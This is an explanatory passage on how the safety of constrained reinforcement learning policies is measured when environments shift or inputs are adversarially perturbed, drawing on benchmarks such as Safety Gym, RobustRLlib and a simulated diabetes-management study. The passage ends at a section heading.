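# Measuring the safety of reinforcement learning under environmental change and adversarial attack

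## How safe reinforcement learning is defined and usually scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, that counts events the designer wants to avoid, such as collisions. The agent has to keep that cost within a limit while it pursues the reward. Researchers mostly check the limit in the same simulator that trained the agent. But a real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, a sensor may drift, or someone may tamper with the agent's inputs. Testing whether the agent still stays within the limit under these conditions takes different measurements.

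A simple example is a small robot that has to reach a goal circle on a flat floor without driving through any of several hazard circles. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments, contains almost exactly this task, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the full situation at one moment: where the robot, the goal and the hazards are, and how fast the robot is moving. The robot receives only an observation, which here means readings from a compass, speed sensors and a simulated lidar that registers nearby objects. An action is a pair of numbers, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns each observation into an action.

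The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and a bonus for arriving. It incurs a cost of 1 for each time step inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. Hazards do not block the robot, so the shortest route to the goal often runs through them. A run from start to finish is called an episode, and Safety Gym rearranges the layout at the start of each one.

### The constrained Markov decision process

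The standard model of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. With $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, and $T$ for the last step, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

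The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward among all policies whose expected total cost is at most $d$, the cost budget. The sum of costs over an episode is called the cost return. The dynamics, $P$, are the probabilities with which each state and action lead to each possible next state. Expected cost depends on $P$ as well as on the policy, so a more slippery floor can make an unchanged policy exceed the cost budget.

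Many papers also multiply each term by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. The scores usually omit this discount, and the difference can be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard entry at step 500 has less than a hundredth of its undiscounted weight.

The cost can instead be subtracted from the reward, with no constraint, but Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell beforehand which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to cut through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a fast benchmark of eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, provides some evidence for this. A standard algorithm with costs subtracted from its reward stayed within budget on 88% of the tasks at the easiest level and 25% at the hardest.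 A "Lagrangian" version, which raises or lowers the penalty during training according to whether the agent is over budget, stayed within budget on 88% and 100%, though it earned little reward.

The constraint limits only the average cost per episode. A robot that touches nothing in nine episodes and then sits in a hazard for 250 steps in the tenth has a mean cost of 25, which satisfies a budget of 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter forms, which limit the probability of a costly episode, the average of the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in each separate state. The plain average remains the most common choice, even though costs can be heavy-tailed, with a few bad episodes contributing much of the total. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) attributes the failure of a rival approach to such heavy-tailed costs. That approach inferred a symmetric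 spread of costs, underestimated the expected cost and produced overly aggressive policies.

### The usual scores, from ten episodes

The mean reward return is the average, over episodes, of the summed reward. The safety scores come from the costs. Suppose that policy A drives the robot through ten episodes of 1,000 steps each, with a budget of 25, and incurs costs of 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20, 40 and 120. Policy B incurs a cost of 26 in every episode. (All the numbers are invented.)

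| Score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost return | 22 | 26 |
| Verdict at a budget of 25 | safe | unsafe |
| Cost rate, per step | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Share of episodes within budget | 80% | 0% |
| CVaR, worst 20% of episodes | 80 | 26 |
| Mean excess in episodes over budget | 55 | 1 |

The mean cost return estimates the left side of the constraint. For A it is 220 / 10 = 22. The cost rate is total cost divided by total steps, which for A is 220 / 10,000 = 0.022. This measure is defined over a whole training run, including early mistakes, so the table treats the ten episodes as the entire run. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. A's worst fifth is the two episodes with costs of 40 and 120, which average 80.

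Judged by the mean, A satisfies the constraint and B breaks it. One of the comparison rules that Ray and colleagues set out ranks every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so B would rank below A whatever reward it earned. Yet B never spends more than 26 steps in hazards, while A once spent 120. A is safer if harm adds up evenly, as tyre wear does, but B is safer if a long stay in a hazard destroys the robot.

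Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate by arguing that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events and that it allows comparison between training runs of different lengths. They concede that it does not distinguish a steady run from one whose cost swings wildly, and that a very long run could "average away" early harm. It has a more basic flaw as a measure of a finished robot's safety in a changed building, because it describes only the robot's training.

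### What the benchmarks report

Safety Gym set the pattern for scoring safe reinforcement learning. Ray and colleagues measure mean return, mean cost return and cost rate in its 18 constrained environments, then divide each by the result for PPO, a common algorithm that here ignores cost. Averaged over the 18 environments, the Lagrangian version of PPO had 0.245 of PPO's cost rate but only 0.24 of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which is designed to respect the constraint at every update, had 0.646 of PPO's cost rate and 0.784 of its return. The random layouts force the agent to generalise a little, but the benchmark draws training and test layouts from the same distribution, with no explicit split between them. Its scores therefore describe performance in the nominal environment, the unaltered one in which the policy was trained.

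Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Its main tables give reward relative to PPO and cost relative to a budget of 25, so a cost above 1.00 is a violation. On the task closest to the running example, PPO scored 1.93 on cost, Constrained Policy Optimization 1.10 and a Lagrangian method 0.91. The Lagrangian method counts as compliant and Constrained Policy Optimization does not, although they differ by about five cost units per episode. The cost column can mislead when read alone, because a robot that goes nowhere counts as safe. When a four-legged robot had to reach the goal, two algorithms scored 0.00 on both cost and reward.

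*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) brought back the cost rate alongside reward and cost, and set the target cost to zero. Several leading methods still had trouble reaching zero violations. None of the three benchmarks includes CVaR in its headline comparisons, and Ray and colleagues mention it only as a possible form of constraint.

Safety evaluations in 2026 use more careful statistics than before, but the main measure, average cost, has changed little. Tomilin and colleagues, who call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for continuous control, average cost over 128 episodes, call a policy safe if that average is below 25, and train each method ten times from different random seeds. They also report cumulative violation, the average amount by which cost exceeded the budget during training. On a task with a speed limit for a humanoid robot, all but one of the constrained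 methods broke the limit at some point in training, though all satisfied it at the end. Work on learning from fixed datasets follows the same convention. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses state-by-state safety information in training but still judges its method by whether average cost stays within budget, to allow comparison with earlier results.

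Other papers add scores of their own:

- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes over the limit and the mean excess in those episodes.
- *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) measures a violation rate over 100 evaluation episodes by default.
- *CSPO* (2026) tracks how long training takes to get back under the limit after a breach.
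- *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts only the runs that reach the goal without violating any constraint.

The last of these addresses the problem of the robot that goes nowhere. It also suits a changing environment because, as that paper points out, a detour around a new hazard changes the reward for a good run but not whether the robot arrived safely.

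### Where a disturbance enters

None of these scores requires the test environment to differ from the training one. Once it does, the first thing to settle is what has changed. The survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, sorts disturbances by four parts of the decision process: observations, actions, transitions and rewards. An earlier benchmark by Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), *safe-control-gym*, could already inject repeatable disturbances into control inputs, state measurements and a robot's inertial properties. The fullest list comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library for testing robust methods, and it has six entries. For the small robot they look like this:

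- Observation: the lidar places a hazard 20 centimetres farther away than it is.
- Action: the policy commands a full turn and a worn motor delivers 80% of it.
- Dynamics: the floor is wet or the battery heavier, so the same action in the same state leads somewhere else.
- Reward or cost signal: the counter misses half of the hazard entries.
- Timing: commands reach the wheels three steps late.
- Meaning of the scene: somebody has repainted the hazards, or put the goal where no training layout ever had it.

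A fixed policy, one that no longer learns, typically does not take the cost as an input, so a faulty cost signal, unlike the other disturbances, corrupts only the score and does not change how the robot drives. During training, the same fault changes what the robot learns.

### Distribution shift and adversarial attack

Any of these disturbances can be either a distribution shift or an adversarial attack. A distribution shift is a difference between training and test conditions that nobody chose in order to harm this particular policy. An adversarial attack is a disturbance that a person or algorithm selected, within a stated limit, to make this policy perform badly. A practical test is whether the disturbance would have changed if the policy had been different. Oil on the floor is a shift, even if a vandal poured it, because it would have been there whatever policy the robot was using.

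The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much an attacker can change. Most attacks on observations that Xu and colleagues review keep the altered observation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. If each lidar reading can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres, random errors push the robot left and right and partly cancel. An attacker working within the same limit can choose the errors at every step to steer the robot into the nearest hazard. A good score under random errors is therefore weak evidence of safety under attack.

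Xu and colleagues draw this line differently, counting random noise as a way of attacking a policy's observations, although it is a shift under the test above. They also note that many training methods use an artificial adversary only to imitate natural uncertainty. The "ghosts" in GUARD, hazards that move towards the robot, are a different borderline case. They respond to the robot's position, but they follow the same rule for every policy, and the robot trains among them. They therefore make the nominal environment harder and are neither a shift nor an attack.

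### What a richer measure has to state

A report of a safety score under changed conditions has to specify those conditions in more detail than "tested with sensor noise." Chen and colleagues specify each one by where the disturbance enters, what it alters, how it is constructed (at random or adversarially, for example), its magnitude, how often it is redrawn, any schedule it follows over time, and the random seed.

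Severity must also be measured carefully, because the size of a disturbance is a poor guide to the damage it does. In one test of a robot policy that uses camera images, the strongest blur altered the images by only 13% but cut task performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and did almost no harm.

Safety scores differ in how they combine results across conditions. A score may be the mean across conditions, the result in the worst condition tested, or the worst-case cost over an uncertainty set, meaning every environment within some stated range. It should also show how often violations occur, how large they are and, where it matters, how long they last without a break. Task reward is not a substitute for these measures. When Chen and colleagues had a robot arm work a drawer, two methods both reached about 99.6% on the task, but one kept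 its joints within the cost budget in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

The last issue is the uncertainty of the estimate, which comes from variation between training runs and from the limited number of test episodes. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval around a method's final score extended about 40% of the mean in either direction with three training seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three seeds happened to agree, which made the result look more certain than it was. Policy A's mean cost of 22 comes from ten test episodes whose costs vary so much that a standard 95% interval runs from below zero to 48. Even with 128 episodes of the same spread, the interval would run from about 16 to 28, which still includes the budget of 25.

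## Simulator tests of fixed policies in altered environments

The most direct way to test whether a policy stays within its cost limit under new conditions is to alter the simulator and run the trained policy again. For the small robot with its hazard circles, researchers train the policy on the normal floor and then freeze it so that it can't learn during the test. They reduce one quantity, for example the grip of the wheels, by a stated amount such as 20%, and leave everything else unchanged. The robot then drives through the same layouts with and without the change, and the researchers compare its reward and cost.

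Using the same layouts on both floors makes the comparison much more precise. A simulator draws its layouts, starting positions and sensor noise from a random number generator, and a number called the seed determines the generator's output. Running both floors with the same seeds therefore pairs each episode on one floor with a matching episode on the other. Suppose policy A, whose ten episodes cost 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20, 40 and 120, incurs 2, 3, 7, 8, 12, 13, 16, 23, 45 and 125 in the same layouts on a slippery floor. (These numbers are also invented.) The mean rises from 22 to 25.4. Each mean is imprecise on its own, with a 95% interval that extends about 26 in each direction. But the cost rises by between 2 and 5 in every pair, and the interval for the average increase runs only from 2.6 to 4.2. The ten pairs therefore show that the slippery floor raises the cost, though they are far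 too few to show whether the cost exceeds the budget of 25. Pairing helps less when a small change sends the robot along a completely different route.

Chen and colleagues use this design for most of the tests in their library, RobustRLlib, with five training seeds per method and 20 paired episodes per condition. They introduce faults in the reward signal during training instead, because such faults cannot affect a frozen policy, and then test the resulting policy in the nominal environment.

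### Gap, retention and severity curve

Researchers summarise the change in a few different ways. Let $M(\pi, e)$ be any measure of the policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, with $e_0$ for the training environment. Then

$$\text{gap} = M(\pi, e_{\text{new}}) - M(\pi, e_0), \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{M(\pi, e_{\text{new}})}{M(\pi, e_0)} .$$

When $M$ measures safety, the difference is called the safety generalization gap. For the two floors above, the gap in mean cost is 3.4. Retention is more commonly used for reward. For example, a robot that earns a reward of 20 on the normal floor and 18 on the slippery one has retained 90% of its performance.

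Retention works badly for cost. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 is a fourfold increase but harmless under a budget of 25. If a policy has no cost on the normal floor, the formula divides by zero. It is better to calculate retention from the share of episodes within budget, although the ratio still doesn't show the starting level. Retention is 0.9 both for a policy that falls from 100% to 90% and for one that falls from 10% to 9%.

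A severity curve plots the measure against the size of the change. Suppose the robot's mean cost is 15 on the normal floor, and 17, 20, 31 and 70 after losses of grip of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The policy then goes over budget somewhere between a 20 and 30% loss of grip. This threshold is useful to an operator, but the average over the five floors, 30.6, doesn't show it. The reward curve belongs next to the cost curve, because on a floor with almost no grip the robot may not get far enough to hit anything.

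### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap in simulated diabetes management. People with diabetes need help keeping their blood glucose in a healthy range, and both too much and too little insulin are dangerous. Every five minutes, the agent recommends an insulin dose and a meal size, either of which can be zero. It observes 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next scheduled meal, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rate. A new patient therefore changes the dynamics without the agent directly observing the change.

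The simulator has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. For each of these nine combinations of age group and diabetes type, Kwon and colleagues trained every algorithm on one patient in episodes lasting one simulated day. They then ran the frozen policies on the other nine patients in the group for seven days. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

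Training penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose, because low glucose can do harm faster. Ignoring the terms for how quickly glucose is changing, the penalty for a reading 10 mg/dL below the target range of 70 to 180 is seven and a half times the penalty for a reading 10 mg/dL above it. For the test, Kwon and colleagues instead used measures from clinical practice. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index averages a score that rises as glucose moves away from about 112 mg/dL. Readings of 70 and 180 both score about 7.7, a reading of 50 scores 22.5 and a reading of 200 scores 11.6. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, measures how much glucose varies.

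No algorithm trained directly on these measures, so a policy cannot do well on them by exploiting a quirk in the training cost. However, they do not show whether the cost return exceeded its budget of 100 per training episode.

The eight algorithms include Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and the Lagrangian version of PPO (PPO-Lag). The other six use different update rules to meet the same kind of cost limit.

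| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Gap | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
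| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

For seven of the algorithms, time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or two to three more hours a day outside the healthy range. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as example targets for the policies. All seven met both targets on the training patients, but none met either on the unseen patients.

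PCPO is the exception, with a gap of +2.0. It kept even its training patients in range only 37% of the time, so its score had little room to fall, and Kwon and colleagues attribute its result to failed training. Lower training scores also go with smaller gaps among the seven that worked, though the effect is weaker. The three with the best scores on the training patients have the three largest gaps, and the two with the worst scores have the smallest. CUP has the second-largest gap in the table but the best time in range on unseen patients. TRPO-Lag has the smallest gap of the seven but also the highest risk index among them. The column for unseen patients is therefore a better basis for choosing a controller for new patients than the gap, which shows only how misleading the training score was.

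### What the gap includes

The test changed both the patient and the length of the run at once. In their slides, Kwon and colleagues list these as separate tests of generalization, one to unseen patients and the other from one day to seven. The gap in the table seems to come from the patients alone, because the paper's appendix describes the results on the training patients as seven-day results too. Isolating the effect of the longer run would require comparing one-day and seven-day results for the same patient, but Kwon and colleagues report no one-day clinical scores.

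Switching to a different simulated patient also changes body weight, insulin sensitivity, absorption and the liver's glucose production together. This is realistic, because real patients differ in more than one respect, but it means the experiment cannot show which parameter caused the harm.

The training patient is always number 1 in the group, and that patient may be easier to control than the other nine. If so, part of the gap would reflect difficult patients rather than poor generalization. Training a separate policy on each of patients 2 to 10 and testing it on the same patient would settle the question, because it would show how well a policy trained for that patient can do.

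The averages also don't show how the harm is spread across patients, which matters greatly for a medical device. A mean of 75% over nine patients could come from nine patients at 75%, or from seven at 87% and two at 33%. The paper's standard deviations describe variation between training seeds after averaging over patients, so they do not distinguish these cases.

### Adding a shield

Kwon and colleagues then ran the same frozen policies with a shield, a filter that checks proposed actions while the agent runs and blocks or discourages those it predicts to be unsafe. This shield forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each of the policy's most likely insulin doses, paired with each possible meal. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that action less probable. If glucose is already below 60, it strongly favours a rescue meal and discourages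 insulin. The forecasting model adapts to each patient using recent readings, so the shielded system uses information about the new patient that the policy alone does not.

The shield helped most with type 2 patients on pumps. CPO's time in range rose by 13.5 percentage points to 95%, and PPO-Lag's rose by 14.2 points to 93%. With type 1 diabetes, six of the eight algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points, while CUP and PCPO fell by about 0.2 points. The shield can only choose among actions to which the policy already assigns a high probability, so it could do little for PCPO.

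For type 2 patients without pumps, time in range improved for every algorithm, but glucose became more variable for three of them. The table compares those three with CRPO, which had the best result in this group. The last two columns give the rates of low-glucose and high-glucose events without and with the shield.

| Algorithm | Change in time in range | Change in variability | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
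|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +4.5 | +4.4 | 17.4% → 9.4% | 0.3% → 1.8% |
| RCPO | +0.9 | +5.0 | 12.7% → 9.1% | 0.1% → 2.1% |
| TRPO-Lag | +0.7 | +5.5 | 20.8% → 14.0% | 0.7% → 3.6% |
| CRPO | +11.8 | −7.3 | 10.4% → 0.1% | 1.6% → 0.0% |

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the extra variability comes from rescue meals, which lift glucose out of danger abruptly. They see this as a sign of effective emergency action rather than instability. The event rates fit that explanation, since lows became much rarer and highs somewhat more common. However, Kwon and colleagues also cite clinical evidence that large swings do harm regardless of time in range, and for RCPO and TRPO-Lag the gain in time in range was less than one point. Whether those patients were better off depends on how a doctor weighs the larger swings against that gain. CRPO's shielded scores have a standard deviation of exactly zero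 across seeds, so they may come from a single run.

A single safety metric can be misleading, as the results of a cruder shield show. This shield applied fixed rules, such as withholding insulin when glucose was below 100 and falling. With type 1 diabetes, it cut PPO-Lag's low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5%, but high-glucose events rose from 2.0% to 14.2%, time in range fell by almost 6 points and the risk index rose from 5.5 to 9.4.

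A shield's intervention rate is also a poor measure of danger. The predictive shield intervened in 28 to 34% of decisions for the seven working algorithms, but only 17% for PCPO, by far the least safe algorithm. PCPO's unshielded runs took about a fifth of the usual computing time, possibly because many ended early. The simulator stops an episode when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL.

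The change of patient affects the shield's forecasts as well as the policy. The shield's limit of 80 mg/dL leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70, roughly twice the typical forecast error of 4.4 in the main accuracy test. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30 for children with type 1. Kwon and colleagues prove a probability bound for the shield, but the bound assumes that forecast errors rarely exceed the margin, and the average error for those children was three times the margin.

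A final experiment varied how often patients followed the recommendations: always, 75% of the time or half the time. This gives a short severity curve for a disturbance to actions. Shielded CPO went from 83.4% time in range to 82.7% and then 80.8%, a retention of 0.97. Shielded CRPO started higher, at 86.2%, but dropped to 79.2% and then 76.5%, a retention of 0.89. Which method does better therefore depends on how well patients comply, although the difference at full compliance is small compared with the variation between seeds. These curves probably overstate performance slightly, because Kwon and colleagues tried several shield strengths at each level of compliance and reported whichever gave the highest time in range. A clinic would have to fix the strength before knowing how well its patients would comply.

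### Severity curves across many tasks

The diabetes study covers one task in depth, while Chen and colleagues tested a broad set of 273 altered conditions. The main grid of 220 conditions covers walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. They used it to test 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 designed for robustness. Another 44 conditions vary how a disturbance arises, for example as random noise or as a steady drift, and the remaining nine combine disturbances.

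The grid has four levels of severity. In the three walking and running tasks, these are changes of 10, 20, 30 and 40% in gravity, body shape or motor strength, in both directions. To compare tasks, Chen and colleagues rescale each average reward so that a fixed low reference, such as a random policy, scores 0 and a fixed high reference scores 100. At the mildest level, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones. At the most severe level, the advantage was 5.1 points, and both groups scored lower than at the mildest level.

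The smaller advantage of robust methods in the hardest conditions is not quite enough to show that they become less useful there. If both groups had lost half of their scores, the advantage would still have halved, even though each group would have kept the same fraction of its score. The advantage must also shrink if every method fails in the hardest conditions, because all the scores then approach the bottom of the scale. Reporting the fraction each group kept, and checking what score is achievable in those conditions, would separate these explanations.

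Some methods build on a stronger standard algorithm, so part of the advantage does not come from robustness. To examine this, Chen and colleagues compared each method with the algorithm it was built on where they could. One family, which learns a generative model of the environment from a fixed dataset, beat the average standard method by 9.8 points but beat its own base algorithm by only 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

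All of these grid scores measure reward. Chen and colleagues scored safety separately for only two simulated robots, a humanoid that walks and an arm that opens a drawer.

In the drawer test, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO performed equally well, but DR-PPO kept 0% of its episodes within the cost budget and SPiDR-PPO kept 84%. Both had trained in simulators with randomly varied physics, but only SPiDR-PPO had a cost constraint, along with an extra penalty wherever its varied simulators predicted different next states. The test used fourteen conditions outside the training ranges, including a cabinet 40% heavier or lighter than normal, when training had covered changes of up to 20%. An episode counted as safe if its total cost for straining the joints stayed below 20.

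This is strong evidence that training with varied physics does not by itself produce safe behaviour, but weaker evidence about the effect of the shift. DR-PPO was not trained to stay within the budget, so it may well have exceeded it in the nominal environment too, and calculating a safety generalization gap would require that nominal figure. The 84% is also an average over fourteen conditions. SPiDR-PPO could have kept 84% of episodes within budget in every condition, or 98% in twelve conditions and none in the other two.

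For the humanoid, safety meant staying upright for 20 seconds while its commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest performance scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of these episodes, but their performance scores came from separate runs under different conditions. Some of the methods had also trained with delays of up to 60 milliseconds, while others had trained with none. The comparison therefore shows which complete training procedure copes better with delay, but it is weaker evidence of how each copes with something new.

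### Disturbances during training

In some similar tests, the disturbance is already present while the agent learns. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, calls this "in-training" evaluation and distinguishes it from "post-training" evaluation, in which the disturbance is present only during the test. Only post-training evaluation tests a fixed policy in conditions it did not encounter in training.

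Their safety experiments use the in-training version. They trained two constrained algorithms, CRPO and a later variant called PCRPO that Gu had helped to develop, on a simulated two-legged walker. They applied random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to either the walker's actions or the cost signal it learned from. CRPO's performance deteriorated quickly. PCRPO held up better, and sometimes did better with noise than without. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the walker's observations reduced the reward of both algorithms. Gu and colleagues report these results as training curves, without final costs or rewards, so the size of the effects is hard to compare with other results.

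Noise in the cost signal could disrupt CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost according to whether its estimated cost is over the limit. The errors have a mean of zero, but by a rough calculation, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 per step typically shift the total cost of a 1,000-step episode by about 9.5. Unless CRPO averages over many episodes, errors of that size can make it choose the wrong kind of update.

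Gu and colleagues ran post-training tests on PPO, an ordinary algorithm without a cost limit. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of a running robot. Reward fell quickly as the noise increased, and it fell more when training had been free of noise. Their results therefore cover safety with noisy training and reward with clean training, but not safety after clean training, the combination that matters most for a deployed robot.

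### Who chooses the changes

In all of these studies, the researchers who built the benchmark chose the changes, and that choice can decide the result. Chen and colleagues tested two strong methods on combinations of disturbances and found that altered dynamics did the most damage in both of the tasks they examined. In one task, a hopping robot, the mass of each body part varied between 0.81 and 1.17 times its normal value. In the other, an arm pushing an object, the mass of the arm's links varied between 0.03 and 32 times normal. Sensor noise would be unlikely to do more damage than a change that large. Both sets of ranges came from published robotics projects, which makes them less arbitrary but does not put them on a common scale.

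Both methods fell below half of their nominal score when all the disturbances acted together, a worse result than under any single disturbance. Changing one factor at a time can therefore miss the failures of a policy that performs well as each factor alone becomes more severe but fails when a heavier load and a late command coincide.

Severity levels have a similar problem. In one of the maze tasks in the main grid, the four levels for motor strength are 80%, 120%, 140% and 60% of normal, so the robot is stronger than usual at two of them. Another maze disturbance, which pushes against the robot's chosen action, appears at the mildest level for methods that learn by interacting with a simulator and at the most severe level for methods that learn from a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such disturbances have no single distance from normal. An average across the fourth level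 therefore mixes very different degrees of difficulty.

One possible common scale is *relative* distance from the training conditions. *CORMA* (2026), a method for obeying several cost limits at once, uses it for tests in which the cost budgets change and the physics stays the same. It classifies each new set of budgets as a slight, moderate or severe shift by its relative distance from the nearest budgets used in training. It also separates shifts in which all the budgets tighten or loosen together from those in which one tightens while another loosens. This second distinction is needed because halving a budget makes the task harder and raising it by the same amount makes it easier, yet the relative distance is the same.

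Measurements from real machines, where they exist, are a better basis for choosing how large a change to test. For the camera-guided robot policy that blur affected badly, Chen and colleagues took a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians from the logs of a physical robot. Both values fall at the second of their four test levels, so the first level is milder than ordinary operation and the top two are harsher. At the largest change they tested, this policy retained 0.95 of its performance under altered gravity, against 0.33 under blur. Tying the test levels to real measurements lets an engineer judge whether a drop like that is likely to occur in use. Otherwise, the comparison mainly reflects how large a change the researchers chose for each factor.

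Finally, an altered task may have no safe solution. On a floor with no grip, every policy slides into the hazards, so a large gap gives no information about the policy under test. In one of the maze tasks, the motor has only 5% of its normal strength, and it is not obvious that any policy could still reach many goals in the 300 steps allowed. Training a specialist policy in the altered environment provides a comparison for the frozen policy. If the specialist meets the cost budget while still doing the task, the frozen policy could have done so too.

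The diabetes experiment happens to include a version of this check. Shielded CPO kept glucose in range 95% of the time for unseen type 2 patients with pumps, so CPO alone, at 82%, fell short of what was achievable. For type 1 patients, the best shielded result was 86%, which could be close to the best achievable for the simulated patients or could reflect a limit of the shield.

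## Measuring safety while the environment keeps changing

The tests described so far change the environment only once, but many real environments keep changing. The small robot's tyres wear down and the floor gets dirtier through the week, until a caretaker replaces the tyres and mops the floor. The order of the episodes then matters, and averaging over them discards that order.

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, use three imaginary agents in a steadily worsening environment to illustrate how an average can hide a decline. All three have an average return of 10, but only the first is a sensible choice for a long deployment, because its return never declines. The second agent's return declines slowly, and the third starts with the highest return and finishes with the lowest.

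An average cost can hide a decline in safety in the same way. Suppose the robot's cost rises evenly from 5 in the first episode to 45 in the last. The mean of 25 meets a budget of 25, but every episode in the second half of the test exceeds it.

### When the tester controls the timing

Fujimoto and colleagues propose something like a car crash test. The tester runs a trained policy in its normal environment for a while, introduces a shift at a chosen moment and lets the policy carry on. A second set of runs uses the same policy and the same seeds but never meets the shift. The tester then compares the two sets by difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the untreated runs from the change in the treated ones:

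$$\text{DiD} = \big(\bar X^{\text{treated}}_{\text{after}} - \bar X^{\text{treated}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(\bar X^{\text{untreated}}_{\text{after}} - \bar X^{\text{untreated}}_{\text{before}}\big).$$

Their $X$ is reward, but the formula works equally well for cost. Suppose the floor becomes wet halfway through the treated runs, with these (invented) mean costs per episode:

| Runs | Before | After | Change |
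|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 4 | 19 | +15 |
| Untreated | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Cost per episode rose by 15 on the wet floor, but it also rose by 2 on the dry floor, perhaps because the battery was running down. The shift therefore added 13, which a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate as 15. Over 50 episodes, the shift added 650 steps in hazards, which Fujimoto and colleagues would plot as the cumulative impact. The robot still meets a budget of 25, so the size of the effect and compliance with the budget should be reported separately.

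The subtraction assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the shift, the treated runs would have changed by the same amount as the untreated ones. On a physical robot, this assumption is partly guesswork. In a deterministic simulator it holds almost automatically, because the same policy with the same seed repeats the same run exactly. The two starting averages are then identical, and the formula reduces to 19 − 6, the paired gap from the previous section measured over time. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for randomness in the environment. When the environment is random, the subtraction still works on averages over many runs, but the result needs an uncertainty interval.

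### When nobody controls the timing

After deployment, there is usually no untreated copy of the robot to compare with. For this case Fujimoto and colleagues recommend forecasting the trend. They use Holt's damped trend method, which keeps a running estimate of the current level $\ell_t$ and slope $b_t$ and projects them $h$ episodes ahead:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\, b_t , \qquad 0 < \phi < 1 .$$

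The factor $\phi$ reduces the slope's contribution with each further episode. The forecast has a 99% prediction interval because 95% intervals tend to be too narrow with this method. One algorithm counts as significantly better than another only if its forecast over the next 100 episodes is higher and the two intervals do not overlap.

Damping the trend is an optimistic assumption when forecasting cost. If cost stands at 10 and is rising by 1 per episode, a forecast with $\phi = 0.9$ levels off at 19 and never reaches a budget of 25. If the rise comes from a robot's tyres wearing steadily, cost would reach the budget in 15 episodes. The forecast is also for an average over seeds, so even a narrow interval gives little information about the occasional disastrous episode.

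### Atari games and a shared power supply

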